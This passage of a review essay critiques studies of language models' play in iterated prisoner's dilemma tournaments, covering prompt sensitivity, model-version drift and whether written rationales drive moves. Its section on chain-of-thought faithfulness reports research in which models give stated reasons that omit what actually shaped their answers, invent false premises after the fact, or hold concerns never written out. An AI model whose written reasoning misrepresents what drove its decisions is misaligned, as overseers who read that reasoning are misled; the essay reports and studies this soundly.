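| OpenAI's model defects | 96 of 126 (76.2%) | 0 of 23 (0%) |

The coding alone could produce the OpenAI result, which Payne and Alloui-Cros call compelling evidence that modelling the opponent enables a model to punish defection. A model that retaliates will usually write that the opponent defected, while a model that cooperates can leave the defection out. Mentioning the defection counts as opponent modelling under Claude's broad definition. Gemini could retaliate without mentioning the opponent because it often justified defection from the payoffs alone.

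They also write that both models, and especially OpenAI's, discussed their opponents less after a defection, whereas a person would pay closer attention. But the share of rationales discussing the opponent fell more for Gemini, from 78.5% of 1,367 to 70.2% of 289. For OpenAI's models it fell from 87.1% of 916 to 84.6% of 149, a drop small enough to be chance.

### The argument that the reasons produce the moves

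Payne and Alloui-Cros consider two alternatives to their view. A rationale could justify a decision already made, or it could be a "spandrel", a by-product with no function. They reject both for three reasons. The model writes its rationale before its move, in one continuous piece of text. The content of the rationales varies systematically with the situation and the move. When a rationale contains a mistake, the move follows from that mistake.

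A language model produces text piece by piece, and each piece depends on everything before it, so a rationale written before the move can influence the move. But the prompt can also influence it directly. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes two paths from the prompt to the answer, one through the written reasoning and a shortcut that bypasses it. A model that takes the shortcut can still write reasoning that agrees with its answer.

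The systematic variation in the stated reasons doesn't show that those reasons affect the models' moves either. When p = 75%, the prompt includes that figure, so a model could defect in response to it and also write about it, without the writing affecting the move. A justification written after the decision would also vary with the situation, because it would have to fit the circumstances to be plausible.

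In the one sampled case where Gemini mentioned the horizon at p = 75% (a 75% chance of the match ending after each round) and still cooperated, it wrote that the match had an expected duration of four rounds. The correct figure is 1.33. Four is the expected length at p = 25%, so Gemini had apparently confused the chance of ending with the chance of continuing. It then argued that several rounds of mutual cooperation would outweigh a single gain from defecting, which is sound reasoning for a four-round match. Payne and Alloui-Cros infer that Gemini would probably have defected without the error.

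In a second case, from a 25% run, OpenAI's model wrote that both players had cooperated for four rounds and that it would continue. Its opponent, Random, had defected in the fourth round. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that a model deciding directly from the record would more likely have defected.

In both cases, the model may instead have given its reason to justify a move it would have made anyway. If Gemini was going to cooperate for some other reason, such as randomness in its output, it would have needed a premise like a four-round match to justify the move. At p = 25%, OpenAI's newer model cooperated in 18.5% of cases after being exploited, so cooperating after a defection was not unusual for it.

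Telling the two readings apart requires knowing how often the same mistake came before a defection. If Gemini often wrote "four rounds" at p = 75% and defected anyway, the mistake was not what made it cooperate. Payne and Alloui-Cros do not report this, but they published every rationale, so the explanations for Gemini's roughly 32 opening C moves in that run could be compared with a sample of the others.

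### Mentioning a factor without using it

In some of the quoted rationales, the models cite the same fact to justify opposite moves. In the three-company tournament, where the termination probability p was 10%, Claude justified a defection against Random by the "high probability of the game ending". In another match against Random, it cited the 10% probability while arguing that cooperation could build a longer relationship. OpenAI's models, also at p = 10%, cited the possibility that the match would end as a reason to defect in one rationale and to cooperate in another. The histories of these matches differed, so the models may have had good grounds for choosing differently, but the termination probability cannot explain the difference because it was the same each time.

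At p = 75%, OpenAI's model cited the chance of the game ending, then cooperated to build trust for later rounds. Payne and Alloui-Cros call the last step almost a non sequitur. They take this response as evidence that the model considers how long the game is likely to last but gives it too little weight. An equally good explanation is that the model repeated a number from the prompt and would have cooperated anyway.

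Liu and colleagues found a similar gap in their repeated games. When the models could see 80 earlier rounds, some mentioned defections in up to 90% of their reasoning texts and still cooperated at high rates, while others largely stopped cooperating.

Poker allows a stricter check, because a player's chance of winning can be calculated. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026), models played Texas Hold'em and wrote down their estimated chance of winning, the chance needed to justify staying in, the rule they were applying and their decision. They almost always carried out the decision they had announced, with mismatch rates of 0.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

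The announced decision followed less reliably from the reasoning before it. In one hand, Claude estimated a 42% chance of winning when it needed 16.7%, restated a rule under which it should raise, and then only called, citing its hand's "marginal strength". Such misapplications made up 218 of the 653 errors that Wang could analyse for Claude, and all but one were too cautious. When the prompt told Claude to apply the rule mechanically, misapplications fell from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. A general leaning towards caution had been overriding the stated rule, much as a leaning towards cooperation could override a stated 75% chance of the match ending.

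### Research on whether written reasoning is faithful

"Chain of thought" is the usual name for reasoning a model writes before its answer. Researchers call written reasoning "faithful" when it reflects what actually determined the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) sets a demanding standard, requiring an explanation to identify all the causally important factors and correctly describe how they led to the decision.

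Many experiments have found that models' stated reasons leave out what influenced their answers. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which researchers planted a misleading hint in a question. Models often followed the hint but gave other reasons for their answer, and models trained to reason at length acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints, including in two of the models that played in the tournaments. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether place A is south of place B and whether B is south of A. They looked for pairs where a model consistently answered yes to both questions or no to both, in line with a general leaning towards that answer.

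GPT-4o mini had the highest rate, 13.49% of pairs, compared with 2.17% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. When asked whether a river in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini compared the hemispheres and correctly answered no. When asked the reverse, it often argued that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents and answered no again. Models also changed facts, such as a film's release date, to suit the answer. Arcuschin and colleagues caution that the wording of a question might change which facts a model recalls, in which case its answer would still be based on those facts.

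In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict five small open models' answers to yes-or-no questions from each model's internal activity just before it began to write its reasoning. On questions about sports, social behaviour and historical anachronisms, the classifiers usually scored above 0.9 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). They scored only 0.69 to 0.88 on logic problems, which benefit most from written reasoning.

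Cox and colleagues then pushed the models' internal activity towards the opposite answer. The models often switched, and some invented a false premise to support the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. This weakens the argument from mistakes, because a model can produce a false premise to support an answer that was already set.

Written reasoning could still sway these models. When Cox and colleagues replaced it with three dots, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 model-task combinations. When they replaced it with reasoning that contained an error, the models adopted the wrong answer more often, and on the anachronisms task every model did so more than half the time. So Gemini's mistaken figure of four rounds could have changed its move even if it was leaning towards defection when it started writing.

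Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, tested whether the internal concepts active during a model's written reasoning drive its answer. They removed the concepts shared by the reasoning and the answer, then measured how much the answer's probability fell. They conclude that establishing faithfulness requires causal tests, not just a resemblance between reasoning and answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends that anyone who uses written reasoning as evidence report whether it represents the model's decision process. By that standard, the correlations in the 2025 tournaments are initial evidence that needs further testing.

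### Tracking a model's beliefs during a match

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Chaipat Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, November 2026) applied such methods to the repeated prisoner's dilemma. An open model with 14 billion parameters, trained to reason at length, played 50 games of 30 rounds against each of five opponents: constant cooperation, constant defection, Random, Tit for Tat and Grim Trigger. The payoffs were the same as in the 2025 tournaments. The prompt showed the last ten rounds and gave a 30% chance of the game ending after each round, which is barely low enough for Tit for Tat to sustain cooperation.

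The researchers cut off the model's reasoning after each sentence and asked it two multiple-choice questions, one about the opponent's strategy and one about its next move. They read the probability of each answer from the model's output. The table compares these probabilities before the model had written any reasoning and after it had finished.

| Opponent | Opponent correctly identified, before → after | Probability of the best move, before → after |
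|---|---|---|
| Constant cooperation | 2% → 88% | 27% → 83% |
| Constant defection | 91% → 96% | 34% → 94% |
| Random | 0% → 26% | 32% → 87% |
| Grim Trigger | 10% → 21% | 41% → 88% |
| Tit for Tat | 49% → 51% | 71% → 35% |

Written reasoning clearly affected this model's moves. It usually helped, but against Tit for Tat, where cooperating was the best reply, it halved the probability of cooperating. The difference between answering with and without reasoning may be somewhat exaggerated, since a model trained to reason before answering may do unusually badly when it has to answer at once.

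The model's belief about its opponent tended to change before its choice of move did. Against constant defection, the belief settled after about 29% of the reasoning, and against Tit for Tat after 88%. The choice of move settled at about 98%. To find the sentences that mattered, the researchers also deleted single sentences and measured how much the model's predictions for the later text changed. In one game against constant cooperation, a sentence about the opponent cooperating in almost all rounds affected the later sentences in which the model settled on the opponent's identity. These results favour Payne and Alloui-Cros's view that identifying an opponent is a step towards choosing a move.

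Gemini did not always need to identify its opponent accurately to choose a good move, however. It rarely recognised Random but still defected against it, because it tended to defect whenever it was unsure. It is therefore risky to infer from Gemini's defections against an erratic player that it had identified its opponent.

The model also got stuck in wrong beliefs about its opponent. In 94.6% of the rounds against Tit for Tat where it ended up misidentifying its opponent, it had identified it correctly earlier in its reasoning. As mutual defections accumulated in the visible history, the model increasingly mistook Tit for Tat for a constant defector and kept defecting, which made Tit for Tat keep defecting too. Over the course of a game, the model expressed doubt less often, whether or not it was right.

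The written reasoning also left out most signs of a concern about exploitation. The researchers found them with the Jacobian lens, a technique that estimates from a model's internal activity which words it is disposed to produce. In one round against Tit for Tat, the lens detected words related to exploitation 605 tokens (words or parts of words) before the model wrote any of them. In 97% of the rounds where the lens detected words such as "vulnerable", "sucker" and "naive", none of them appeared in the text. This does not prove that the concern affected the models' moves, because the researchers did not test whether removing it changed them.

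The study is narrower than the tournaments, covering one model and only fixed opponents. The researchers say the model's internal beliefs guide its decision but are not the only cause. The model also wrote long chains of reasoning, while the models in the 2025 tournaments each wrote a short paragraph, so the writing may have mattered less in the tournaments.

### Changing the reasoning to see whether the move changes

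Two experiments by Liu and colleagues come closer to a causal test in repeated games. In one game, with 80 earlier rounds visible, Llama 3.3 cooperated on every move when it gave only its decision, but on 6.9% of moves when it had to reason first, the largest gap they found for this model. Asking a model to reason first can therefore change its play drastically, but this does not establish that the particular reasons it gave produced its choices.

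Liu and colleagues also trained a small model, Mistral-7B, on reasoning that looked ahead to future rounds. The training texts came only from a game about contributions to a common pool, but cooperation also rose in other games, from 85.3% to 100% in the prisoner's dilemma with 80 rounds visible and from 34.8% to 100% in a trust game. The researchers chose the texts for their style of reasoning, regardless of the move, but 98% of the texts ended in cooperation, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate.

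Models can differ in style without explaining their choices in writing. Pal and colleagues found distinct styles even though their prompt forbade any explanation. The instruction did not rule out reasoning altogether, because a model can reason without displaying it, as GPT-5 did in their experiment.

Payne and Alloui-Cros did not alter any rationale to see whether the move changed. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* runs this kind of test by inserting errors into written reasoning and measuring the effect on what follows. The same method could be used on Gemini at p = 75%, by starting its rationale with the claim that the match should last four rounds and checking whether it opens with C more often than its usual 3%. The reverse test would give OpenAI's model the correct figure of 1.33 rounds and check whether it starts to defect.

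Such a test would need a control. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) describes an experiment in which models chose between candidates and researchers then supplied the fact that a model had named in its reason for a rejection. This changed the choice, but so did the placement of an edit, whatever it contained. A change in Gemini's opening move would therefore be informative only if an irrelevant insertion of the same length did not change the move.

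## How far the styles depend on the wording of the prompt

Payne and Alloui-Cros changed the termination probability between tournaments but reported no test of a different wording, so their evidence that the fingerprints persist covers only one prompt. Every model received the same instructions, so the wording alone cannot explain why Gemini and Claude played differently. But two models that differ under one prompt might play alike under another, or even swap styles. A fingerprint would then describe a model together with a prompt, and it would be a poor guide to how the model plays under other prompts.

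### Nine added sentences

Pal and colleagues tested the effect of wording by adding one of nine sentences at a time to their neutral prompt. Four of the sentences encourage competition, four encourage generosity, and "Play like a pro" could be read either way. The table shows how many times each model cooperated across the same five questions, each asked 50 times as before, so 250 means the model always cooperated and 0 means it always defected.

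| Added sentence | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 113 | 100 | 177 | 190 |
| Maximize your own number of points | 0 | 12 | 15 | 154 | 100 |
| Exploit the other agent as much as possible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 11 |
| Try to get more points than the other agent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 101 |
| Think about winning | 0 | 11 | 0 | 125 | 100 |
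| Play like a pro | 155 | 117 | 105 | 167 | 100 |
| Accumulate many points, but do not exploit | 250 | 202 | 250 | 230 | 204 |
| Maximize your points, keep in mind the other's welfare | 200 | 240 | 226 | 200 | 191 |
| Think about fair outcomes | 200 | 248 | 203 | 201 | 199 |
| Be a saint | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 199 |

Adding "Maximize your own number of points" changes the prompt's meaning very little, because the prompt already defines the final reward as the total number of points. Yet with this addition Claude switched from Forgiver to constant defection, and Gemini and GPT-4o cooperated only after mutual cooperation, and only occasionally then. GPT-5 and Llama kept conditional strategies. GPT-5 still cooperated on every first move and in 38 of 50 answers after mutual defection, while Llama played Grim Trigger.

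Constant defection is a poor way to follow this instruction in a repeated game, because it gives up the gains from mutual cooperation. Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o seem to have taken it as a request to be selfish, without working out which strategy would earn the most.

Adding "Be a saint" to the prompt made every model except Llama cooperate unconditionally, so a constant defector could score 5 points against them in every round. With this instruction, Llama never cooperated after being exploited, although it sometimes did when the prompt had no added sentence.

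Most of the nine sentences tell a model what to aim for, so large changes under them are unsurprising. An assistant that ignored "Exploit the other agent as much as possible" would be failing to follow its instructions. "Play like a pro" is vaguer, which makes it a better test of whether a style is fragile. It barely changed the answers of Gemini, GPT-4o and GPT-5, but the number of answers in which Claude cooperated after exploiting the other player fell from 50 to 5, and Llama's fell from 49 to 0. This willingness to make amends was the main trait that Claude Sonnet 4 shared with the Claude model of the 2025 tournaments.

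Claude went from the most cooperative of the five models without an added sentence to the least cooperative when told to maximise its own points. The next table shows how often, out of 50 answers, four of the models cooperated after being exploited under the four generous sentences. In the 2025 fingerprints, Claude did this most often, followed by OpenAI's model and then Gemini.

| Added sentence | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
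|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulate many points, but do not exploit | 50 | 50 | 30 | 2 |
| Maximize your points, keep in mind the other's welfare | 0 | 26 | 0 | 40 |
| Think about fair outcomes | 0 | 3 | 1 | 48 |
| Be a saint | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Telling the models not to exploit produces roughly the 2025 order, and telling them to think about fairness reverses it. Results from either prompt alone would have supported a confident description of the three companies' styles.

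### Familiar names and disguised games

The 2025 prompt included an instruction for every model to maximise its total score, which is close to the sentence that made Claude Sonnet 4 always defect. But all three companies' models cooperated readily in the three-company tournament, so such an instruction does not have a fixed effect. These models were different from Claude Sonnet 4 and wrote out their reasons before choosing a move. The wording also differed, since "total score" emphasises the player's own interest less than "your own number of points", and the prompt used the familiar letters C and D for the moves.

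A model that recognises the prisoner's dilemma can draw on decades of published advice about it, or respond to the pleasant associations of the word "cooperate". To reduce this, researchers rename the moves or hide the game in another story. Pal and colleagues used L and R. Gao and Raffo called the moves Blue and Yellow and lowered the temptation payoff from 5 to 4, though their prompt also told the model that it was a human with limited ability to compute optimal strategies. Affonso used abstract labels and randomised them, which also keeps a model's preference for a particular letter from being mistaken for a preference for cooperation.

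Renaming the moves can greatly change how a model plays. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a series of prompts given to four models with 8 to 72 billion parameters. The first prompt names the game and gives the equilibrium as a hint. Later prompts remove the hint, present the game as a neutral task, rescale the payoffs, and finally replace the words Cooperate and Defect with Circle and Square. The larger models cooperated at or near 100% of the time as long as the original words remained. With Circle and Square, all four models played an erratic mixture of the two moves.

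The smallest model cooperated 2% of the time when the prompt named the game and 100% of the time when the same payoffs appeared as a neutral task. Its defection depended on recognising the game by name and not on calculating from the payoffs, even though it looked like good game theory.

Other models are less sensitive to the names of the moves. Akata and colleagues renamed the moves and replaced points with dollars or coins, and according to Pal and colleagues' review, GPT-4 kept playing much like Grim Trigger. Models also cooperated readily when Pal and colleagues called the moves L and R, and the Qwen model that Gao and Raffo tested cooperated in every round when the moves had colour names. Familiar words may raise cooperation in some models, but they are not the only reason models cooperate.

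Loaded words can affect play in the same way as familiar ones. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) uses two versions of a ten-round game with the standard payoffs. In one, the model chooses whether to cooperate or defect, and in the other, whether to "cooperate fairly" or "exploit the other person for personal gain". *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) compares a standard, a moralised and a risk-based description of the same payoffs and reports that the description affects both cooperation and scores.

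Wording also affects the strategies that models write in advance. Willis, Du and Leibo (2025) found that the format of the prompt changed how well aggressive strategies did against cooperative ones. According to Pal and colleagues' summary of the result, ChatGPT-4o wrote more effective aggressive strategies than Claude 3.5 Sonnet when the prompt used game-theoretic language. An evolutionary comparison of the two companies' models could therefore give different results if the researcher described the task differently.

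### Larger numbers and other languages

Multiplying every payoff by ten should not change how a model plays, because the thresholds for cooperation are ratios such as (T − R)/(T − P), in which the factor cancels out. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, used this to test whether models respond to the game or to how it is written. They multiplied the payoffs by ten factors, from 0.01 to 1,000, and wrote the prompt in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic.

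Each of five models played ten-round games against a copy of itself and knew the length in advance. The prompt described a criminal interrogation in which players choose Option A or Option B and try to keep their penalties low. At the original scale, each player gets a penalty of 2 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and the other player 10. One line also described each player as either cooperative or selfish. The experiment covered 10,000 games and 200,000 decisions.

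| Model | Cooperation rate, lowest to highest across the ten factors | Effect of the cooperative line, factors of 0.1 and below | Effect of the cooperative line, factors of 0.25 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1% to 45.2% | −22.2 points | +20.7 points |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% to 68.0% | −13.5 | +1.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2% to 87.2% | −45.6 | +22.4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 39.9% to 49.4% | −91.1 | −67.9 |
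| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% to 91.0% | −44.1 | −30.3 |

The effect of the cooperative line is the cooperation rate of players told they were cooperative minus the rate of players told they were selfish. All five models' cooperation rates varied with the scale of the payoffs by more than chance would explain. Grok mostly defected when the payoffs were tiny and mostly cooperated at ordinary scales. The models' rates often moved in opposite directions, so the average describes none of the models well.

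Across the ten scaling factors, Gemini's lowest cooperation rate was above the highest rate of either Claude or the GPT model. The order was therefore stable under rescaling, but it reversed the 2025 ranking. The models and rules also differed from those of 2025, so the wording may not be the cause of the reversal.

Some of these results may come from models mistaking the penalties for rewards. A model that did so would see Option B as the selfish choice, because B would score 10 instead of 6 against Option A and 2 instead of 0 against Option B. It would then choose B when told to be selfish, and the study counts B as cooperation. This would explain why Qwen and Grok cooperated more under the selfish line at every scale. The Arabic and Chinese prompts make this mistake easier, because they list penalties but tell the model to maximise a reward.

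Han and colleagues confirmed that they had scored the moves correctly, but this does not test whether the models understood the game. They suggest other causes, including differences in training between companies and the unusual way models process small decimals, and say that their design cannot separate them. If misreading played a part, the cooperation rates measure comprehension as well as style.

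Many of the same researchers had suspected a misreading of this kind in their strategy-recognition study of December 2025. In that study, Huynh and colleagues multiplied the payoffs by 0.1, 1 and 10 in English and Vietnamese. GPT-4o became more selfish as the payoffs shrank, Mistral Large tended the other way, and Claude 3.5 Haiku showed no consistent trend. In Vietnamese with the smallest payoffs, Claude appeared to be maximising its penalties.

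The evidence on particular languages is contradictory. The main text of Huynh and colleagues' paper reports that constant defection was most common in Arabic, followed by Vietnamese, and that this ordering held across models. The appendix instead reports that English had the most constant defection and Vietnamese the most unconditional cooperation. Han and colleagues found that the most cooperative language differed from model to model. Changing the language can clearly change how models play, but this evidence gives little support to claims that models take on the culture of the prompt's language.

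The language of the prompt can affect cooperation as much as which company made the model. Huynh and colleagues also ran a game in which three players could contribute to a common pool. When the prompt told the models to be cooperative, cooperation rates in English and Vietnamese differed by as much as 29 percentage points. The gap was largest for GPT-4o and almost zero for Mistral Large.

Telling models to be rational can even push the play of different families in opposite directions. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, a paper by Za, Panos and Čuhel from a workshop at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, reports this effect among seven leading models that made more than 200,000 decisions in game scenarios. Giving all models the same prompt is therefore fair in one sense, but it does not put them on an equal footing, because models can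 interpret the same words differently.

### Variety of style and memorisation

Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the variety of styles is evidence against memorisation, because all the models have read about Tit for Tat and its success and should play alike if they were only repeating the literature. They add that memorisation would help little in their tournaments, because matches ended at random, a Random player added noise, and matches between language models had no precedent in the literature.

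The weakness of the first argument is that two models can recall different things. Companies choose different training texts and train their models differently afterwards, so one model might tend to reproduce the advice to forgive and another the proof that defection dominates in a single round. Payne and Alloui-Cros chose models from different companies to find out whether differences in training lead to different fingerprints. If they do, differences in what the models recall could be one reason.

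Random endings and random players have been in the literature since Axelrod's tournaments. General advice such as "cooperate first and retaliate when provoked" applies to any opponent, so a model does not need to have read about the exact one it faces.

Gemini's collapse in cooperation at p = 75% is better evidence that a model was not just repeating a default strategy. But a model could also apply the textbook rule that defection is rational when there are no future rounds, without calculating anything. Memorisation and reasoning are hard to separate here because applying a remembered rule to a new case involves both.

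Less familiar versions of the game better test whether models only repeat well-known strategies. Pal and colleagues asked for moves after two visible rounds partly because researchers have written far less about strategies that use two rounds of history. The strategies from Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 still sustained full cooperation with a copy of themselves, and no opponent could earn more against them than that copy did, while those from Gemini and Llama did not form an equilibrium. This suggests that some models can go beyond well-known strategies, but the prompt still used the standard payoffs, which a model might recognise even without the usual names.

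### Two ways a style could survive rewording

Rewording the prompt can change which model is more forgiving, as well as how forgiving each one is. Some of the sentences Pal and colleagues added to their prompts made Claude more forgiving than Gemini, and others did the reverse. A ranking can hold across a narrower set of prompts, as Gemini's lead did across Han and colleagues' ten payoff scales.

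A model's style could instead be a stable pattern of response to changes. Pal and colleagues' results with a neutral prompt offer some evidence of this. Besides the termination probability, they varied x, the payoff a player gives up by cooperating. The payoffs were 10 for mutual cooperation, x for mutual defection, 10 + x for exploiting and 0 for being exploited. With these payoffs, Grim Trigger can sustain cooperation only if the continuation probability is at least x/10, so cooperation becomes harder to sustain as x grows.

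The models differ in which changes to the prompt affect their play. Gemini 2.5 Pro opened with C in 46 of 50 answers when the cost x was 1 and in 5 when it was 9. GPT-5's cooperation after mutual defection fell from 49 answers to 24. Both models had also cooperated less when the match was more likely to end. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the same answers at every cost from 1 to 9 and at every termination probability, but adding a single sentence to the prompt could make it always defect or always cooperate.

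Pal and colleagues changed the numbers under only one wording of the prompt. Gemini became more cautious and Claude did not, but it is unknown whether this difference would hold under another wording. A proper test would repeat the numerical changes under several rewordings that keep the rules and the goal the same, and confirm that the models understand each version.

Za and colleagues' results suggest that part of a model's style carries over to new scenarios. After observing a model in 5 to 10 scenarios, their method explained about half of the variation in its behaviour in new ones (average R² of 0.51, and 0.70 in the best case). The 2025 fingerprints come from a single scenario with one number changed, and the method needs more scenarios than that to predict a model's play even this accurately.

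## Whether a style belongs to the company or to the model version

Za and colleagues' method predicts a model's behaviour from that model's earlier choices. The 2025 labels are broader because they attach a style to a company, and companies regularly replace their models. Payne and Alloui-Cros based the labels on five small models: two from OpenAI, two from Google and one from Anthropic. If Google's training makes Gemini ruthless, later and larger Gemini models should be ruthless too.

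### Twenty-five models in the same games

Affonso, who found that Gemini 3 Pro cooperates until the last round and then defects, tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. Ten of the games test cooperation, and the rest cover coordination, competition, trust, fairness, bargaining, strategic depth and risk. Each prompt gave the rules and the full history, and the model chose between two neutral letters. The models knew the number of rounds in advance, which was ten in most of the cooperation games, so no game could end at random.

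Cooperation rates, pooled over the ten cooperation games, ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. By comparison, Affonso cites a survey of experiments in which people cooperated about 37% of the time in a single-round prisoner's dilemma. The table groups the three companies' models by size class and lists them from older to newer.

| Company | Size class | Cooperation rate by version |
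|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Nano | GPT-4.1: 15.1%, GPT-5: 1.5% |
| OpenAI | Mini | GPT-4o: 50.3%, GPT-4.1: 38.5%, GPT-5: 6.3% |
| OpenAI | Full size | GPT-4.1: 53.7%, GPT-5.3: 23.0%, GPT-5.4: 48.4% |
| Google | Flash | Gemini 2.0: 8.3%, 2.5: 28.5%, 3: 56.8% |
| Google | Pro | Gemini 3: 56.2%, 3.1: 35.7% |
| Anthropic | Haiku | Claude 4.5: 39.8% |
| Anthropic | Sonnet | Claude 4.5: 69.0%, 4.6: 70.9% |
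| Anthropic | Opus | Claude 4.5: 70.4%, 4.6: 71.5% |

OpenAI's small models became much less cooperative with each generation, while Google's Flash models became much more so. By the third generation, Google's small model cooperated nine times as often as OpenAI's, even though Google was the company labelled "ruthless" and OpenAI the one labelled "cooperative".

Neither trend extends to the larger models. GPT-5.3 cooperated in 23.0% of its moves and GPT-5.4 in 48.4%, and their 95% intervals (17% to 29% and 40% to 57%) do not overlap. Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated about 20 percentage points less than Gemini 3 Pro. Successive versions from one company can therefore differ as much as models from two different companies.

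Cooperation fell eightfold from OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini. Affonso describes the decline as 33-fold, but that figure compares GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Nano, which is in a different size class. Based on the rates, a firm upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects about twice as often, in 94% of moves instead of 50%. Affonso incorrectly warns that it would defect 33 times more often.

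Anthropic's larger models look stable, but Affonso tested only versions 4.5 and 4.6, which are too close together to show a trend. The study also included no Claude 3 model, so it does not directly compare the Claude of the 2025 tournaments with its successors.

### Two groups of models with different opponents

In Affonso's study, sixteen models, mostly small, played one another, themselves and a set of fixed strategies, with five trials for each combination. Nine larger models played only the fixed strategies, with one trial each. As a result, the rate for Claude Opus 4.6 is based on 72 matches, compared with 439 for GPT-4o Mini.

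The difference in opponents affects Anthropic most, because its Haiku models were in the first group and its Sonnet and Opus models in the second. Opponents cooperated in 72% of the rounds that Claude Opus 4.6 responded to, but in only 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Some of this gap comes from the models' own play, since a player that cooperates more gets more cooperation back. But Haiku also played models such as GPT-5 Nano, which almost always defected.

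After the first round, Opus cooperated 68% of the time and Haiku 37%, a gap of about 31 points. Based on the published response rates, the gap would have been roughly 12 to 17 points if both models had kept their own response rates but faced opponents who cooperated equally often. The larger Claude models are probably more cooperative than the small ones, but the difference is smaller than in the raw figures.

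Among the 20 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the company predicts cooperation no better than the experimental group does, although Affonso calls the company the dominant predictor. Differences between the company averages account for about 36% of the variation in cooperation rates, and the division into two experimental groups accounts for about 38%. The groups differ in both model size and choice of opponents, so the division is not a cause in itself.

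Another weakness is that the rates pool ten games. Affonso's overview figure labels them as prisoner's dilemma rates, including the 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, but the detailed results show that they cover all ten cooperation games. Four of these are prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs. The others include public goods games and a shared resource that collapses if players take too much. In both kinds of game, players choose amounts, so the researcher needs a rule for what counts as cooperation.

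In the harshest of the four prisoner's dilemmas, a lone defector gets 7 points, so two players who take turns exploiting each other average 3.5 points a round, more than the 3 they would get from steady cooperation. A model that defected half the time in this game could therefore have been coordinating well with its opponent.

### Forgiveness in the newer models

Affonso also measured how often each model cooperated after its opponent had cooperated and after its opponent had defected, and sorted the models into types.

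| Model | After opponent cooperates | After opponent defects | Affonso's type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | Strict reciprocator |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 5.1% | Strict reciprocator |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | Grudge-holder |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.0% | 11.1% | Moderate reciprocator |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.8% | 4.8% | Strict reciprocator |
| GPT-4o Mini | 67.2% | 18.3% | Moderate reciprocator |
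| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | Unconditional defector |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | Anti-reciprocator |

The label "grudge-holder" is misleading. Affonso applies it to models that cooperate more than 60% of the time after cooperation and less than 3% of the time after defection, and compares them to Grim Trigger. But Tit for Tat would get the same label, with rates of 100% and 0%, even though it never holds a grudge. Detecting a grudge would require checking whether a model resumes cooperating after its opponent does. GPT-4.1 also meets the definition, with rates of 72.2% and 1.5%, but Affonso lists it as a strict reciprocator.

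Llama's row conflicts with Pal and colleagues' results. In their test, the same Llama model always cooperated after mutual cooperation but cooperated less often after a defection. In Affonso's test, it cooperated more often after its opponent defected than after its opponent cooperated. The known last round, the other games or the choice of letters could have caused the reversal. One passage in the study's supplement suggests that the letter for cooperation could change from one round to the next, which would have made the history hard for a model to read.

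Two of the 2025 models, GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, also played in Affonso's study, and both were in the group of 16. They had cooperated in 87.6% and 85.2% of their moves in the advanced 10% run, but in only 50.3% and 28.5% in Affonso's study. OpenAI's model still cooperated more than Google's. The known last round and the opponents, which included constant defectors, probably lowered both rates.

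The two models' forgiveness changed much less. In the 2025 tournaments at p = 10%, GPT-4o Mini cooperated after an opponent's defection 9% to 47% of the time, depending on the run and on its own previous move, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 3% to 15% of the time. Affonso's figures of 18.3% for GPT-4o Mini and 11.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash are within these ranges.

Claude's small model is the exception. In 2025, Claude 3 Haiku cooperated after 62.6% of unprovoked defections and 39.7% of mutual ones, so at least 39.7% overall. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated after 5.1% of defections, which took Claude from the most forgiving in 2025 to less forgiving than both GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The opponents and rules also changed, which may have contributed, but the two unchanged models behaved roughly as before, so the new version of Claude is the likelier explanation.

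Among the larger models, Claude is slightly more forgiving than Gemini. The Sonnet and Opus models cooperated after 4% to 9% of defections, and the two Gemini Pro models after 0.4% and 2.8%. The counts behind these rates are small. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated about 8 times out of 179 and Gemini 3 Pro 5 times out of 181, too few to tell the two models apart.

### Similar words and different moves

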